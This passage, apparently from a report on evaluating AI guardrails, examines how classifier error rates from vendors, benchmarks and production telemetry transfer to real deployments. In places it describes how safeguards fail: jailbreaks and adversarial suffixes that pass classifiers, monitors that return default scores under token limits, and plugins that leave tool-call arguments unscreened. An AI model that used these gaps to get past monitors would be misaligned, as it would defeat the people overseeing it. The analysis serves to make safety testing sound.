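Even the guardrail's share of refusals doesn't measure how much harm it prevented, because the model might have refused the blocked requests anyway. The next table gives WildGuard's results on undisguised requests. The last column compares successful attacks without and with the guardrail, and every figure is out of 100.

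| Model | Did WildGuard receive the request? | Guardrail blocks | Model refusals | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | Yes | 100 | 0 | 5 → 0 |
| InternVL3-8B | No | 0 | 91 | 8 → 7 |
| Pixtral-12B | Yes | 100 | 0 | 45 → 0 |
| Pixtral-12B | No | 0 | 36 | 60 → 59 |

When WildGuard received the requests, it blocked all of them with either model. This prevented 5 successful attacks on InternVL3, which refuses most such requests by itself, and 45 on Pixtral, which doesn't. When WildGuard received none of the requests, the InternVL3 system still refused 91 of 100. A vendor could report that as 91% safety for a "guarded" system, but a deployer who used the same setup with Pixtral would see only 36 of 100 refused.

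The models and tests are small, so the exact numbers won't carry over to other products, but the split looks reliable. The researchers devised the analysis after seeing their first results, then registered two predictions and confirmed both on 20 new sets of 100 prompts.

A laboratory that builds a guardrail for its own model can reasonably report a combined score, because its customers get both together. A deployer buying a separate guardrail needs results with and without it, on a model like its own. Anthropic gives this comparison for its system for blocking chemical-weapons requests, in which classifiers cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Those figures are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the reduction would be smaller for a model that refused more of the attacks without the classifiers.

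### How integration changes the error rates

Lakera's advice to customers shows how the same guardrail can make different errors on the same conversation, depending on how the messages are labeled. Chat software gives each message a role: "system" for the developer's instructions, "user" for what a person types, "assistant" for the model's replies and "tool" for what a tool returns. Lakera says the most common cause of false positives is sending the developer's instructions under the user role.

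Suppose a shop's software joins "You are a helpful assistant for our customers" and "Where is my parcel?" into one user message. The guardrail may well flag the message as an attack, because attackers often write text that imitates a developer's instructions. The shop adds the same instructions to every question, so it could get false alarms on a large share of its traffic. If the shop sent its instructions separately, the guardrail might pass all of these harmless questions.

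The opposite mistake, putting untrusted text in the system message, would cause missed attacks. *Guard API Endpoint*, Check Point's current documentation for the Lakera product, states that the product treats system messages as trusted and doesn't screen them. If a deployer pasted a customer's uploaded document into the system message, the product wouldn't screen that document. Check Point tells deployers to send such documents as user messages.

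Check Point also screens only the latest exchange in a conversation and uses earlier messages as context. It expects the deployer to call the guardrail at every step. If an agent takes ten steps and the deployer calls the guardrail only after the last, the guardrail doesn't screen the first nine.

Microsoft also says that its guardrails perform better when they can tell system, user and assistant text apart.

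Third-party software can also limit what reaches the guardrail. Check Point's Lakera guardrail screens the tool calls an agent proposes, but only if it receives them. A plugin that connects Lakera to the API gateway Apache APISIX doesn't send it the arguments of those calls, such as a payment's recipient and amount. If a reply consists only of a tool call, the plugin releases it without a scan. A deployer using this plugin couldn't rely on any test result for dangerous tool calls. Sometimes the gap is deliberate, as in the auto mode of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, which leaves some file edits unchecked.

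The test and the deployment can also differ in when the guardrail screens a reply. A deployer can screen it once it is complete or in pieces as the model writes it. Check Point gives the example of a model writing a cheerful paragraph in which someone likes to "kill time" with video games. If the guardrail screens the text just after "kill", it flags a harmless sentence that it would pass a moment later. A false positive rate measured on complete replies would not include these errors.

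The threshold is the most obvious setting. In Check Point's *Policies*, the company describes four levels of sensitivity:

| Level | Check Point's description, in short |
|---|---|
| L1 | Lenient, with very few false positives |
| L2 | Balanced, with some false positives |
| L3 | Stricter, with false positives but very few missed threats |
| L4 (default) | "Paranoid", with more false positives and almost no missed threats |

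Check Point gives no error rates for the levels, so a customer can't tell from the descriptions how switching levels would affect errors. Lakera's guide also doesn't specify which level its typical false positive rate of about 0.1% applies to. A customer who chose L4 for its detection and expected 0.1% false positives might be combining the properties of two configurations, as a careless summary of Anthropic's paper would.

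### The vendors' complaint about outside tests

Vendors can fairly object that outsiders often test their products with the wrong settings. Lakera asks prospective customers not to evaluate its product with the default policy, because that policy is the strictest. Check Point applies the default policy whenever a request doesn't name a project, and runs all the guardrails it manages at L4. An outsider who opens an account and starts sending prompts could easily test this setup by accident and report a false positive rate that no customer with a well-configured product would see.

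Other mistakes make the product look weaker than it is. Check Point's "Detect" mode lets a customer monitor threats without blocking anything, and it always sets the main result field, "flagged", to false. A tester who read only that field would record 0% recall, even if the detailed results showed that the guardrail had caught every attack.

A tester can also choose a policy that doesn't fit the test. Lakera points out that asking how to build a bomb is not, by itself, a prompt attack, so a tester who has switched on only the prompt-attack detector shouldn't count its failure to flag that question as a miss.

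Shared test software can introduce its own errors. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Lakera Guard* explains that its library accepts either a list of messages with roles or a plain string, which it wraps as a single user message. If a dataset stores the developer's instructions and the user's question as one string, a tester who passes that string unchanged will make the role mistake that Lakera warns about.

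Check Point goes further and says that accuracy measured on "a small or untuned setup is not representative". This is true for a customer that has tuned the product, but tuning takes some work. Check Point's *AI Guardrails Integration Guide* suggests about 6,000 representative data points for calibrating the detectors and policy. The customer would also need separate data to measure the results.

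By the same reasoning, tuned results are a poor guide to how a system performs for customers who keep the default settings, which the vendor chose. A company that switched on Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails without adjusting it, for example, would see performance closer to the default-settings results of Kang and colleagues than to a calibrated figure. An outside test is most useful when it covers both the default and the vendor's recommended settings, and reports detection and false positives for each.

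### Changes after the test

A deployer can match every tested setting when it installs a guardrail and still end up with a different system, because vendors change defaults and replace models. Google's safety filters for the Gemini API, which developers use to build on its models, are a well-documented case. The filters estimate how likely a text is to be harmful and block it if the estimate is above a chosen threshold.

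An older version of Google's documentation listed the default for all categories as "Block some", which blocks content with a medium or high probability of harm. In another version, Google changed the default to "Block none" for newer stable models and kept "Block some" for most others. The current page, *Safety settings*, lists the default as "Off" for Gemini 2.5 and later.

A developer who tested an application with an older model and the default filters, then switched to a newer model, could have lost the adjustable filters without changing a safety setting. Google attributes the change to "the model's inherent safety" and keeps some protections that nobody can turn off, such as those against child abuse material. More of the application's refusals now have to come from the model, so the old test results for the filters no longer apply, though the application may be just as safe as before.

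A vendor can also change which requests its guardrail examines. Until February 2026, Google's Model Armor skipped a request if the language it detected differed from the one the developer had specified. It now evaluates such requests in the specified language, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*. An earlier test on multilingual traffic could have recorded skipped requests as missed attacks, and those results would be out of date even if the classifier had not changed.

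Sometimes the vendor replaces the classifier itself. Lapine (2026) announced in March that the security firm CrowdStrike had moved its malicious-prompt detector to an ensemble, a group of models working together. Customers got the new version automatically. Lapine reports better accuracy but gives no error rates for either version, so a customer with test results for the old detector can't tell how far those results apply to the new one.

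Vendors usually make such updates to improve their tools, which would otherwise fall behind new attacks, but an update can also make a customer's existing settings unreliable. OpenAI warns that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, and that customers who built their own rules on its scores may need to recalibrate them. Shire and Kim found the same problem with probes, where a fixed threshold could produce many more false alarms after an update.

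Check Point lists changes to its guardrails by release number for customers who run the software themselves. One release retrained the prompt-injection model to cover new kinds of attack. Another adjusted the moderation models to reduce false positives, especially about weapons, and removed some common phrases from a list of text that the guardrail lets through. Removing those phrases should help the guardrail catch more attacks but could also cause new false positives, so a customer can't assume that every release lowers both error rates.

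A deployer can guard against changed defaults by setting every threshold explicitly, but changed models are harder to guard against. A company that runs the guardrail on its own servers may be able to stay on the version it tested, but it would then miss improvements. A company that uses a hosted service usually has to accept the new model, and can find out what changed only by rerunning a fixed set of its own labelled examples with the same roles, policy and threshold.

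## The argument from production telemetry

A vendor who measures a guardrail on live traffic does not have to show that the test data resemble deployment, which is the hardest step in arguing that results from benchmarks, chat logs or synthetic examples will transfer. Live traffic contains the real inputs at the real base rate and reaches the guardrail through the real software, so the test matches deployment, at least for the product and period that the records cover.

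Production telemetry records the guardrail's decisions but not whether they were correct. It shows how often the guardrail flagged requests, but someone has to check those requests to learn how many were flagged correctly, and search the rest to learn what the guardrail missed.

### Constitutional Classifiers++ in shadow mode

In a shadow deployment, a vendor runs a guardrail on live traffic and records its decisions without acting on them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe one for the successor to Anthropic's 2025 classifiers. The new system looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic tried it on traffic to its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. It works in four steps:

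1. While Claude writes a reply, a probe reads the model's internal states and keeps a running score for the exchange.
2. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from its smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5.
3. The system combines the two raw scores, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier a weight of 0.45.
4. If the combined score is too high, the system flags the exchange. In normal use it would then refuse, but in shadow mode it only records the flag.

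The trial ran from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%, or 1 query in 2,000. The paper gives no query count, but sampling error is probably small. With a million independent queries, the margin of error would be about 0.004 percentage points. A sample of 5,000 conversations, the size Anthropic used for its 2025 classifiers, would contain two or three flags at this rate.

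Shadow running can also catch systematic mistakes before they affect anyone. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes an AI agent monitor with a rule that flags repeated boilerplate as a sign of fabricated content. On the first production run, the rule flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately shared. The developers fixed the rule the same day, and the monitor then ran for 26 days without flagging anything. An offline test would have found this problem only if someone had thought to include star ratings.

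A guardrail in shadow mode never refuses anyone, so the trial can't show whether its refusals would lead attackers to reword their requests or frustrated customers to leave. If an older guardrail stays active during the trial, it also cuts off some conversations, so the new one can't be tested on how they would have continued.

Vendors and deployers may also use shadow traffic to improve the guardrail, which makes the same traffic less useful as a test. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system Uber built to keep its customer-facing agents within their intended tasks. In shadow mode, Uber looks for legitimate requests that the guardrail's list of permitted tasks doesn't cover and adds them to the list, which should reduce false positives. But if Uber then measured the guardrail on those same requests, it would get a better result than it could expect on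 later traffic.

### Comparing 0.05% with earlier figures

Anthropic compares the 0.05% with the 0.38-point rise in refusals it reported for its 2025 classifiers, and calls the change an 87% drop. The improvement looks much smaller in the paper's own comparison of four systems. To get a fair baseline, the researchers rebuilt the older design, which judges prompts and replies separately. They also tested two intermediate designs that used an "exchange classifier", which reads each reply together with its prompt.

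| System | Flag rate set on WildChat | Refusal rate in production | Serious jailbreaks found in red teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 0.1% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| One exchange classifier | 0.1% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 0.1% (second classifier alone) | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Final system, with probe | Not given | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

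The final system refused about a third less traffic than the rebuilt older design, but more than either intermediate design. More than nine-tenths of the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% therefore occurred between two versions of the old design. Different thresholds, traffic or counting methods could explain that part of the fall. The 0.38 percentage points were refusals beyond those the model made by itself, in one small sample, whereas the later figures are shares of all production queries. The final system's main advantage is that it needs about a fortieth of the computing power of the single exchange classifier.

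The table also allows a rare check of how well a public dataset predicts production flag rates. Anthropic set the thresholds of the first three systems using WildChat, and the flag rate on WildChat was 1.4 to 2.8 times their rates in production. The WildChat rate was therefore roughly the right order of magnitude, but it was the same for the first two systems, whose production rates differed by a factor of nearly two.

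Even that comparison is loose, because the systems may have faced different traffic. According to the paper's appendix, each production rate comes from the first week after that system's deployment. For the final system, the paper reports 0.05% for both that week and the month in shadow mode, and it's unclear whether these are two measurements or one.

### Flag rates and false positive rates

If π is the base rate, then

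flag rate = π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate

Telemetry supplies only the left-hand side. Many combinations of the three unknowns on the right give the same answer. Here are three ways for a guardrail to flag 500 of a million requests, or 0.05%:

| Harmful requests | Caught | Missed | Harmless requests flagged | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 0.05% | Undefined |
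| 400 | 400 | 0 | 100 | 0.01% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 400 | 4,600 | 100 | 0.01% | 8% |

A vendor watching only the flag rate couldn't distinguish the perfect detector in the second row from the nearly useless one in the third.

Anthropic's public summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, confuses the two rates. The paper defines the 0.05% as the proportion of queries refused, but the summary calls it a refusal rate "on harmless queries". That wording suggests someone separated the harmless queries from the harmful ones, a step the paper does not describe.

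The mistake doesn't make the system look better than it is, though. When harmful requests are rare, the false positive rate can't be much higher than the flag rate, because the two would be about equal even if every flag were wrong. So 0.05% is a useful rough ceiling on the false positive rate for this traffic, but it doesn't limit how many harmful requests the system could have missed.

Turning the ceiling into an estimate takes little labour. Reviewers would need to check about 400 randomly chosen flags to estimate what share were correct, with a margin of error of at most 5 percentage points. A vendor who quotes a false positive rate on production data, as Lakera and Check Point do, needs this step or a similar one. Privacy may be a bigger obstacle than labour, since the reviewers would be reading customers' conversations.

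### One vendor's traffic and another deployer's

The 0.05% figure is for requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one month. It's an average over many kinds of users, and a deployer may serve only one kind.

Suppose that 1% of a vendor's traffic concerns chemistry or biology, and that its guardrail flags 4% of those requests and 0.01% of all others. The overall flag rate is 0.05%. At a drug company where 80% of requests concern chemistry or biology, the same guardrail would flag 3.2% of requests, 64 times the vendor's overall rate. These numbers are invented, but the 2025 classifiers showed a milder version of this pattern on chemistry chats. Cunningham and colleagues also found that their probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, but they don't give the rates.

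Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested for this problem. They trained their probes for detecting cyberattack requests partly on random traffic from one Google product, then used traffic from a different product to set thresholds and measure errors. They also set the thresholds on prompts unrelated to coding and tested on coding prompts. The probe they selected flagged 0.7% of these ordinary short prompts. That figure is better evidence of how the probe would behave on an unfamiliar product than a rate from the training product would be, although both products are Google's.

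A model's approval rate on production traffic can also depend on how the company samples that traffic. Uber tested candidate models on several sets of harmless queries from one production agent. One small model, Qwen2.5-3B, approved 67% of a random sample but only 49% of the most frequent queries. The model Uber chose approved at least 99% of every set.

### Misses leave no record

When a guardrail wrongly blocks a customer, it leaves a flag to review and often annoys the customer, but an attack it misses appears in the log as an ordinary request. Telemetry therefore tends to expose guardrails that block too much and to make those that block too little look good.

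DeepMind ran all the probes below on prompts of up to about a million tokens. The harmless prompts combined real coding requests with large amounts of code, and the harmful ones hid a cyberattack request in similar material.

| Probe | Harmless long prompts flagged | Harmful long prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention probe, trained on short prompts | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Simple averaging probe | 0.5% | 99.1% |
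| Probe that the team selected | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| MultiMax probe with 20 heads | 82.1% | 0.0% |

On live traffic, where almost every long prompt is harmless, the last probe's failure would be obvious within minutes, while the first two would look like the best of the four. The team had to build labelled attacks to discover that those two missed nearly all of them. Google has since put probes into production for Gemini, but the error rates that Kramár and colleagues report come from offline tests.

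A guardrail can also stop raising alerts because it has broken. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) used reasoning models as monitors and limited how many tokens they could generate. When the limit was too low, the models used all their tokens on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, so the software assigned a default score. With a 16-token limit, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each produced no valid scores in 100 attempts.

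o3 needed a limit of 46 tokens for half its answers to be valid on simple harmless prompts, and 117 on harmful prompts with attack text attached. At a limit between the two, the monitor would usually work on ordinary traffic and usually fail on attacks. Leong didn't separate the effect of harmful content from that of prompt length. Whichever caused the difference, a vendor who checked the monitor only on everyday requests could easily overlook the fault.

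A low miss rate in production can also reflect how rare attacks are. Pal and colleagues report "a very low false-block and false-allow rate" in production, yet the model Uber deployed approved 15% of the generic attacks in an offline test. Both can be true if the "false-allow rate" is measured as a share of all traffic. If 1 request in 1,000 were an attack, missing 15% of attacks would produce a rate of only 0.015%. Another model Uber considered approved 7% of the attacks, but it took 150 milliseconds to answer, compared with 95 for the deployed model, and blocked slightly more harmless requests.

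### The cost of looking for misses

The direct way to find misses is to read a random sample of the requests that the guardrail let through. By the rule of three, if 1 in 10,000 of these requests is a miss, reviewers must read about 30,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. At one minute each, the review would take 500 hours and probably turn up about three misses. To estimate the miss rate to within 20% of its value, reviewers would need to find nearly 100 misses, which means reading almost a million requests.

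A review that finds no misses is also weaker evidence of high recall in products where the guardrail catches fewer harmful requests. Suppose reviewers read 30,000 unflagged requests and find no misses. By the rule of three, there are at most about 100 misses per million requests. If the guardrail correctly catches 400 harmful requests per million, its recall is at least 80% (400 of 500). If it catches only 40, its recall could be as low as 29% (40 of 140).

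The reviewers also have to be extremely accurate. If they mark 1 in every 1,000 harmless requests as harmful, they'll report about 30 false misses along with the three real ones. A second reading of everything they mark would remove most of the false misses, but it wouldn't recover any real ones they overlooked.

Cunningham and colleagues' evidence on misses comes from red teaming rather than traffic. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found one serious jailbreak, defined as an attack that gets the system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in enough detail. No attack got answers to all eight. The rate of serious jailbreaks per query was about a quarter of the older design's, but because it rests on a single success, it is weak evidence that the new system is better. If the two were equally vulnerable, the new one would do at least this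 well about 15% of the time, assuming independent queries.

The results also depended on who was looking for jailbreaks. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the version with two exchange classifiers, but expert testers outside the programme found one using automated tools and a lot of effort.

### Reviewing the suspicious traffic first

Reviewers can save a lot of work by dividing unflagged requests into groups (strata) and sampling some more heavily. A two-stage system like Anthropic's provides an obvious split between requests the probe escalated and those it didn't. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system let nearly all of that through.

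Out of a million requests to a system of this kind, about 54,500 are escalated but not flagged, and the probe does not escalate another 945,000. If there were 100 misses and 90 were in the smaller group, reviewers would need to read only about 1,800 requests from that group for a 95% chance of finding at least one miss.

Vendors estimate the total number of misses by scaling up the misses found in each group's sample to the group's full size. If they find 3 misses in 2,000 escalated requests and none in 1,000 of the others, they estimate about 82 misses in total. If the tool correctly caught 400 harmful requests, its estimated recall is 83%. But finding no misses in 1,000 requests from the large group of other requests is still compatible with a miss rate of 0.3% there, which would mean about 2,800 more misses and recall near 12%.

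Stratified review is therefore efficient at finding near misses, which are requests the guardrail scored close to its blocking threshold. It does little to find attacks that the guardrail scores as clearly harmless, which is the result a skilled attacker is trying to get. Reviewers need another way to choose which requests to check in the large group with such scores.

### A second model's opinion

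An AI model can read far more traffic than people can. Anthropic tried this in 2024 with Clio, a tool that summarises conversations, groups similar ones and describes each group without showing staff the conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of a run on 100,000 conversations at $48.81.

Researchers used Clio to check Anthropic's safety classifiers of the time on a random sample of Claude.ai conversations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. The researchers then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so one measure accounted for about half the variation in the other.

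The disagreements were more useful than the correlation, because a vendor can act on them without knowing its overall miss rate. The classifiers often wrongly flagged advice on CVs, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 60% of conversations in a cluster of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content.

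The correlation is weak evidence that the classifiers judge individual conversations correctly. In a cluster of 100 conversations, 10 of them harmful, a classifier could flag 10 harmless ones and miss every harmful one, and its flag rate would still match the true rate. Tamkin and colleagues also treated Claude's ratings as the correct answers, so any harm that both Claude and the classifiers overlooked would count as agreement. They acknowledge that Clio can't find an isolated extreme case of misuse or prove that a kind of misuse is absent. The published results also leave out business customers, so they don't describe the traffic most deployers have.

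Comparing two classifiers on each request avoids the averaging. Leong generated attack text that pushed 49 harmful prompts below one classifier's threshold, then scored them with other classifiers. Llama Guard 3's scores differed enough from the first classifier's to raise an alarm on 37 of the 49. Random text of the same length raised only 6 alarms, so the difference wasn't caused by gibberish alone.

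The false alarms would be hard to handle in production. Leong set the alarm level so that 5% of clean inputs would exceed it, which is 50,000 alarms per million harmless requests. A language model, GPT-4o mini, did better as the second judge, catching 84% of the attacks and wrongly flagging 0.7% of 1,000 harmless prompts. But if a million requests included 100 such attacks, reviewers would still have to sort through about 7,000 false alarms to find 84 real attacks.

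Attackers can also target both models. In a test with two closely related classifiers whose weights the attacker could read, Leong's attack fooled both on 6 of the 13 prompts that both had initially judged unsafe. Suffixes aimed at only one classifier didn't fool Llama Guard in any of 50 attempts, so a second model helps a deployer most when attackers don't know which model it is.

### Appeals and customer reports

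Appeals against refusals help a vendor find false positives. If 20 users appeal and reviewers uphold 18 of the appeals, the guardrail wrongly refused at least 18 requests. The true number is probably higher, because many users reword the request or give up instead of appealing. Appeals can't reveal misses, because a user whose jailbreak worked has no refusal to appeal.

Deployers can fill part of this gap because they see the results. Ming and colleagues report that Sangfor learns about new categories of harm mainly from its customers. One bank, for example, noticed that the guardrail had let through requests for help with gambling. Sangfor's staff collect examples of new jailbreak techniques from customer feedback, internal red teaming, research papers and security forums.

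Sangfor adds an automatic search for harms that nobody has reported. The software uses numerical representations of meaning to measure how far each conversation is from its ten nearest neighbours in the guardrail's training data. It groups the most unusual conversations, and staff review any group of at least 30. This can flag traffic that the guardrail classifies as harmless, which a review based on the guardrail's own scores could not do. The search misses an attack that appears only 20 times, or one that closely resembles the training data.

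Ming and colleagues report that over two months from April 2026, Sangfor's largely automated update system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff having to take over. Each update took 16 to 24 hours. This is impressive evidence of how quickly Sangfor repairs known gaps, but 14 out of 15 isn't a detection rate, because the 15 threats are only those that somebody noticed and no one knows how many others there were.

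### Watching for drift

Drift detection can help a vendor check, without new labels, whether good labelled results from March still hold in June. The vendor stores the guardrail's scores from a period when it was known to work, and sets up an alarm for when recent scores look different.

Leong's main detector compares the two sets of scores using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. Let F_old(x) be the share of stored scores at or below x, and F_new(x) the same share for the latest 100 or 200 scores. Then

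D = the largest value of |F_new(x) − F_old(x)| over all x

The detector raises an alarm when D passes a threshold, which Leong set using streams without any shift. In the main experiment, each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as jailbreaks or paraphrased harmful requests. In 86.8% of the 800 runs, which covered four classifiers, the detector raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without the change. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 prompts. False alarm rates ranged from 2% to 9.5%, depending on the classifier.

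These results come from an unusually large change, since nearly all the traffic switched from harmless to harmful at once. If only a share s of recent requests comes from a new source, D can't exceed s, apart from chance variation. With 100 scores in each set, chance alone typically produces a D of about 0.12, so a new attack that makes up 1% of traffic would be indistinguishable from chance. In Leong's simulations, this detector was reliable only when about 20% of traffic changed. Methods that accumulate small differences over time reliably detected a change in 4% of traffic, but only after more than 900 requests.

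Ordinary variety in prompts can also trigger the detector. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including code and creative writing, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on a representative mixture lowered it to 2.6%. A vendor that calibrated drift detection on one customer's traffic could therefore give another customer many false alarms.

The detector is weakest against attacks that fool the classifier it monitors. Leong ran it on such attacks, and it missed them in 38 of 40 runs. A successful attack gives a harmful prompt a harmless-looking score, so the scores barely change. Even a correct alarm shows only that the traffic has changed. Someone still has to label new examples to find out whether the guardrail now makes more errors.

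### What companies keep back

Companies that do measure live performance often leave out the figures deployers need to interpret it. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SIRF*, are unusually open about this. They describe a model that the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu uses to judge whether accounts break its rules. The model screens accounts rather than conversations with an AI system, but the measurement problems are much the same.

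In one use, the model reviews decisions to freeze accounts. Wu and colleagues report that wrongful penalties fell by about 70%, and that the company unfroze accounts for on the order of a million users. They withhold absolute volumes, exact thresholds, results by channel, business impact and confidence intervals "for compliance", without naming the rules. They say the production results support the claim that the system works but don't measure the size of its effect.

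A 70% reduction could mean that wrongful penalties fell from 10% of decisions to 3%, or from 0.1% to 0.03%, so another platform couldn't tell from it how many of its own users the model would wrongly penalise. There is also no published figure for how many released accounts belonged to people who were breaking the rules.

The company also ran a randomised experiment, which is stronger evidence than most vendors offer. Users in the group with the new model were more active each week, by a high single-digit to low double-digit percentage. Wu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model had released legitimate users' accounts. But users can't do much with a frozen account, so releasing a fraudster's account would raise activity too. The experiment shows that the releases changed behaviour, but it is much weaker evidence that they were correct.

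The offline test that accompanies these results has a similar gap. Its 1,000 accounts follow the "live production distribution", but 59.6% of them are risky. Such a high share is very unlikely among a platform's users in general, so an earlier filter may have already picked out these accounts. The labels come from the platform's enforcement outcomes and random human checks, so some of the company's past mistakes may count as correct answers.

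Vendors have understandable reasons for secrecy. Exact thresholds might help attackers, and Tamkin and colleagues note that usage data can reveal a provider's user base to competitors. Even a confidence interval can reveal traffic volume. A vendor who published a flag rate of 0.05% with a margin of 0.004 points would disclose a sample of about 1.2 million requests. But these reasons don't apply to the results of a review of flagged requests. A vendor could report that reviewers had checked 400 random flags and judged 100 wrong without revealing its traffic, its thresholds or any customer's conversation.

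## The argument from outside testing

A vendor can also cite a test run by a university, a public body or a testing firm, and argue that a deployer can therefore trust the result to hold in use. Outside testers have less reason to favor the product, and they may catch mistakes that the vendor would overlook.

Outside testing mainly supports the claim that the guardrail had the reported error rates in the test. It does not by itself show that the test resembles deployment. If a neutral tester runs a guardrail on chatbot prompts from 2023, the measured error rates are trustworthy for those prompts, but a bank whose agents read invoices may learn very little from them.

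### Degrees of independence

A test can be independent in some respects and not in others. When a vendor commissions a test, as Anthropic did for Claude Code's auto mode, the tester may choose the data and settings but still be paid by the vendor. Academic work can have commercial ties too. Two of the researchers who developed *PolyGuard*, the benchmark on which Kang and colleagues compared 19 guardrails, work for an AI security company.

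Control over publication matters as much as who funds the testing. Suppose a guardrail catches 80% of attacks, and ten outside testers each try it on 100 attacks. Their results would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and the best of the ten would average about 86%. A vendor that quoted only the best result would typically overstate the catch rate by about 6 points, even if every tester were honest and independent.

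### GuardBench and IBM's ranking

*GuardBench* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2024) is about as independent as a guardrail benchmark gets, since its makers work for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and don't sell a guardrail. They considered more than 100 safety datasets, kept 35 and built five new ones. The 40 datasets label each prompt or conversation as safe or unsafe. Bassani and Sanchez tested 13 models on them, leaving out commercial services such as OpenAI's moderation API.

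IBM's guard models later scored well on the GuardBench leaderboard, which IBM Research described as an independent measure of how well guardrails detect harmful content, hallucinations and jailbreak attempts. IBM Research reported scores of 86% and 85% for its top four models, and between 76% and 82% for the four models from NVIDIA and Meta in the top ten.

Bassani and Sanchez did not test the last two items. They excluded datasets designed for jailbreak testing, keeping only the plain harmful prompts from them, and none of their 40 datasets is about hallucinations. A deployer worried about jailbreaks therefore can't rely on the ranking, even if it is independent.

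The scores are also hard to interpret because so much of the test material is unsafe. Nineteen of the 40 datasets contain no safe items at all. To see how much this matters, imagine a useless filter that flags everything. Its recall is 1 and its precision equals the unsafe share π, so

F1 = 2π/(1 + π)

The next table compares this filter with Llama Guard 2, using the results and shares of unsafe items that Bassani and Sanchez published. For datasets with only unsafe items, they report recall instead of F1, but the useless filter scores 1 on either measure.

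| Test material | Share unsafe | Llama Guard 2 | Filter that flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 7% | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| OpenAI's moderation dataset | 31% | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| BeaverTails | 55% | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Prompts translated into German | 61% | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| The 19 unsafe-only datasets, averaged | 100% | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| All 40 datasets, averaged | | 0.71 | 0.79 |

Of the 13 models in the paper, only a strict variant of Llama Guard averages higher than the useless filter, by less than a point. If the leaderboard also weights the 40 datasets equally, the filter would score about 79% on it, higher than two of the four NVIDIA and Meta models in the top ten.

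IBM's best models beat that by about seven points, and nothing suggests that they flag everything. But a deployer can't work out from 86% how often the models block acceptable requests. As of May 2025, Bassani and Sanchez's leaderboard page listed detailed results as "Coming soon". In their paper, they warn against drawing broad conclusions about a model's quality from good results on the unsafe-only datasets.

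Choosing a metric requires judgement, and independent researchers differ on it. Harsh and colleagues treat recall as the critical measure for safety because they consider missed harm riskier than a false alarm. But a filter that flags everything has perfect recall, so no guardrail could beat it on recall alone.

IBM also cites the results as confirmation that its models work in languages they had not been trained on. GuardBench's German, French, Italian and Spanish prompts are machine translations of English ones. Native speakers checked about 100 in each language and rated them above four out of five on average. The prompts can therefore test whether a guardrail works on Italian text. For example, MD-Judge, one of the best models on the English prompts, fell from an F1 of 0.86 on those to 0.66 in Italian. But translated prompts probably contain little of the slang and local references that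 Italian customers would use, so a good score would leave some doubt about how well a guardrail would work on real Italian traffic.

Even a neutral tester has to configure each guardrail, and the configuration can change the ranking. Bassani and Sanchez ran Mistral-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, first with its developer's moderation instructions and then with the policy written for MD-Judge. With the second policy, its F1 rose from 0.42 to 0.67 on ToxicChat but fell from 0.65 to 0.43 on the HarmfulQA conversations. The two policies overlapped heavily in meaning and differed mostly in wording and structure.

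Vendors can also prepare for public test sets. A small model trained on ToxicChat's training data scored 0.82 on ToxicChat's test set and 0.45 on BeaverTails. Bassani and Sanchez marked such cases in their results, and the best ToxicChat score among unmarked models was 0.68. Vendors may not disclose this kind of training in their press releases.

It isn't clear who ran IBM's models for the leaderboard. On the GuardBench software page, Bassani invites developers to get in touch if they want to submit results, and IBM doesn't say whether it did. The software is public, so anyone can rerun the open models and check the results.

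### A sponsored comparison

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis published *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* "in partnership with NVIDIA", whose guard models were among those tested. Artificial Analysis describes the analysis as independent but doesn't explain what NVIDIA contributed or whether NVIDIA had any say over the datasets.

The sponsorship is less worrying for a deployer because Artificial Analysis discloses enough of its method for a sceptic with the right hardware to repeat most of the work. It names its three datasets, gives the number of prompts from each and publishes the full instructions it wrote for the models. It ran models as their developers document, and reports recall and specificity (the share of safe prompts allowed through) as well as F1.

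Overblocking also lowers scores more on these datasets than on GuardBench. The main score is the average F1 on ToxicChat, XSTest and WildGuardTest. XSTest has 250 safe prompts containing alarming words and 200 unsafe ones. A filter that flags everything would score about 0.13 on ToxicChat and 0.62 on XSTest, so it would average only 0.58 even with a perfect score on WildGuardTest.

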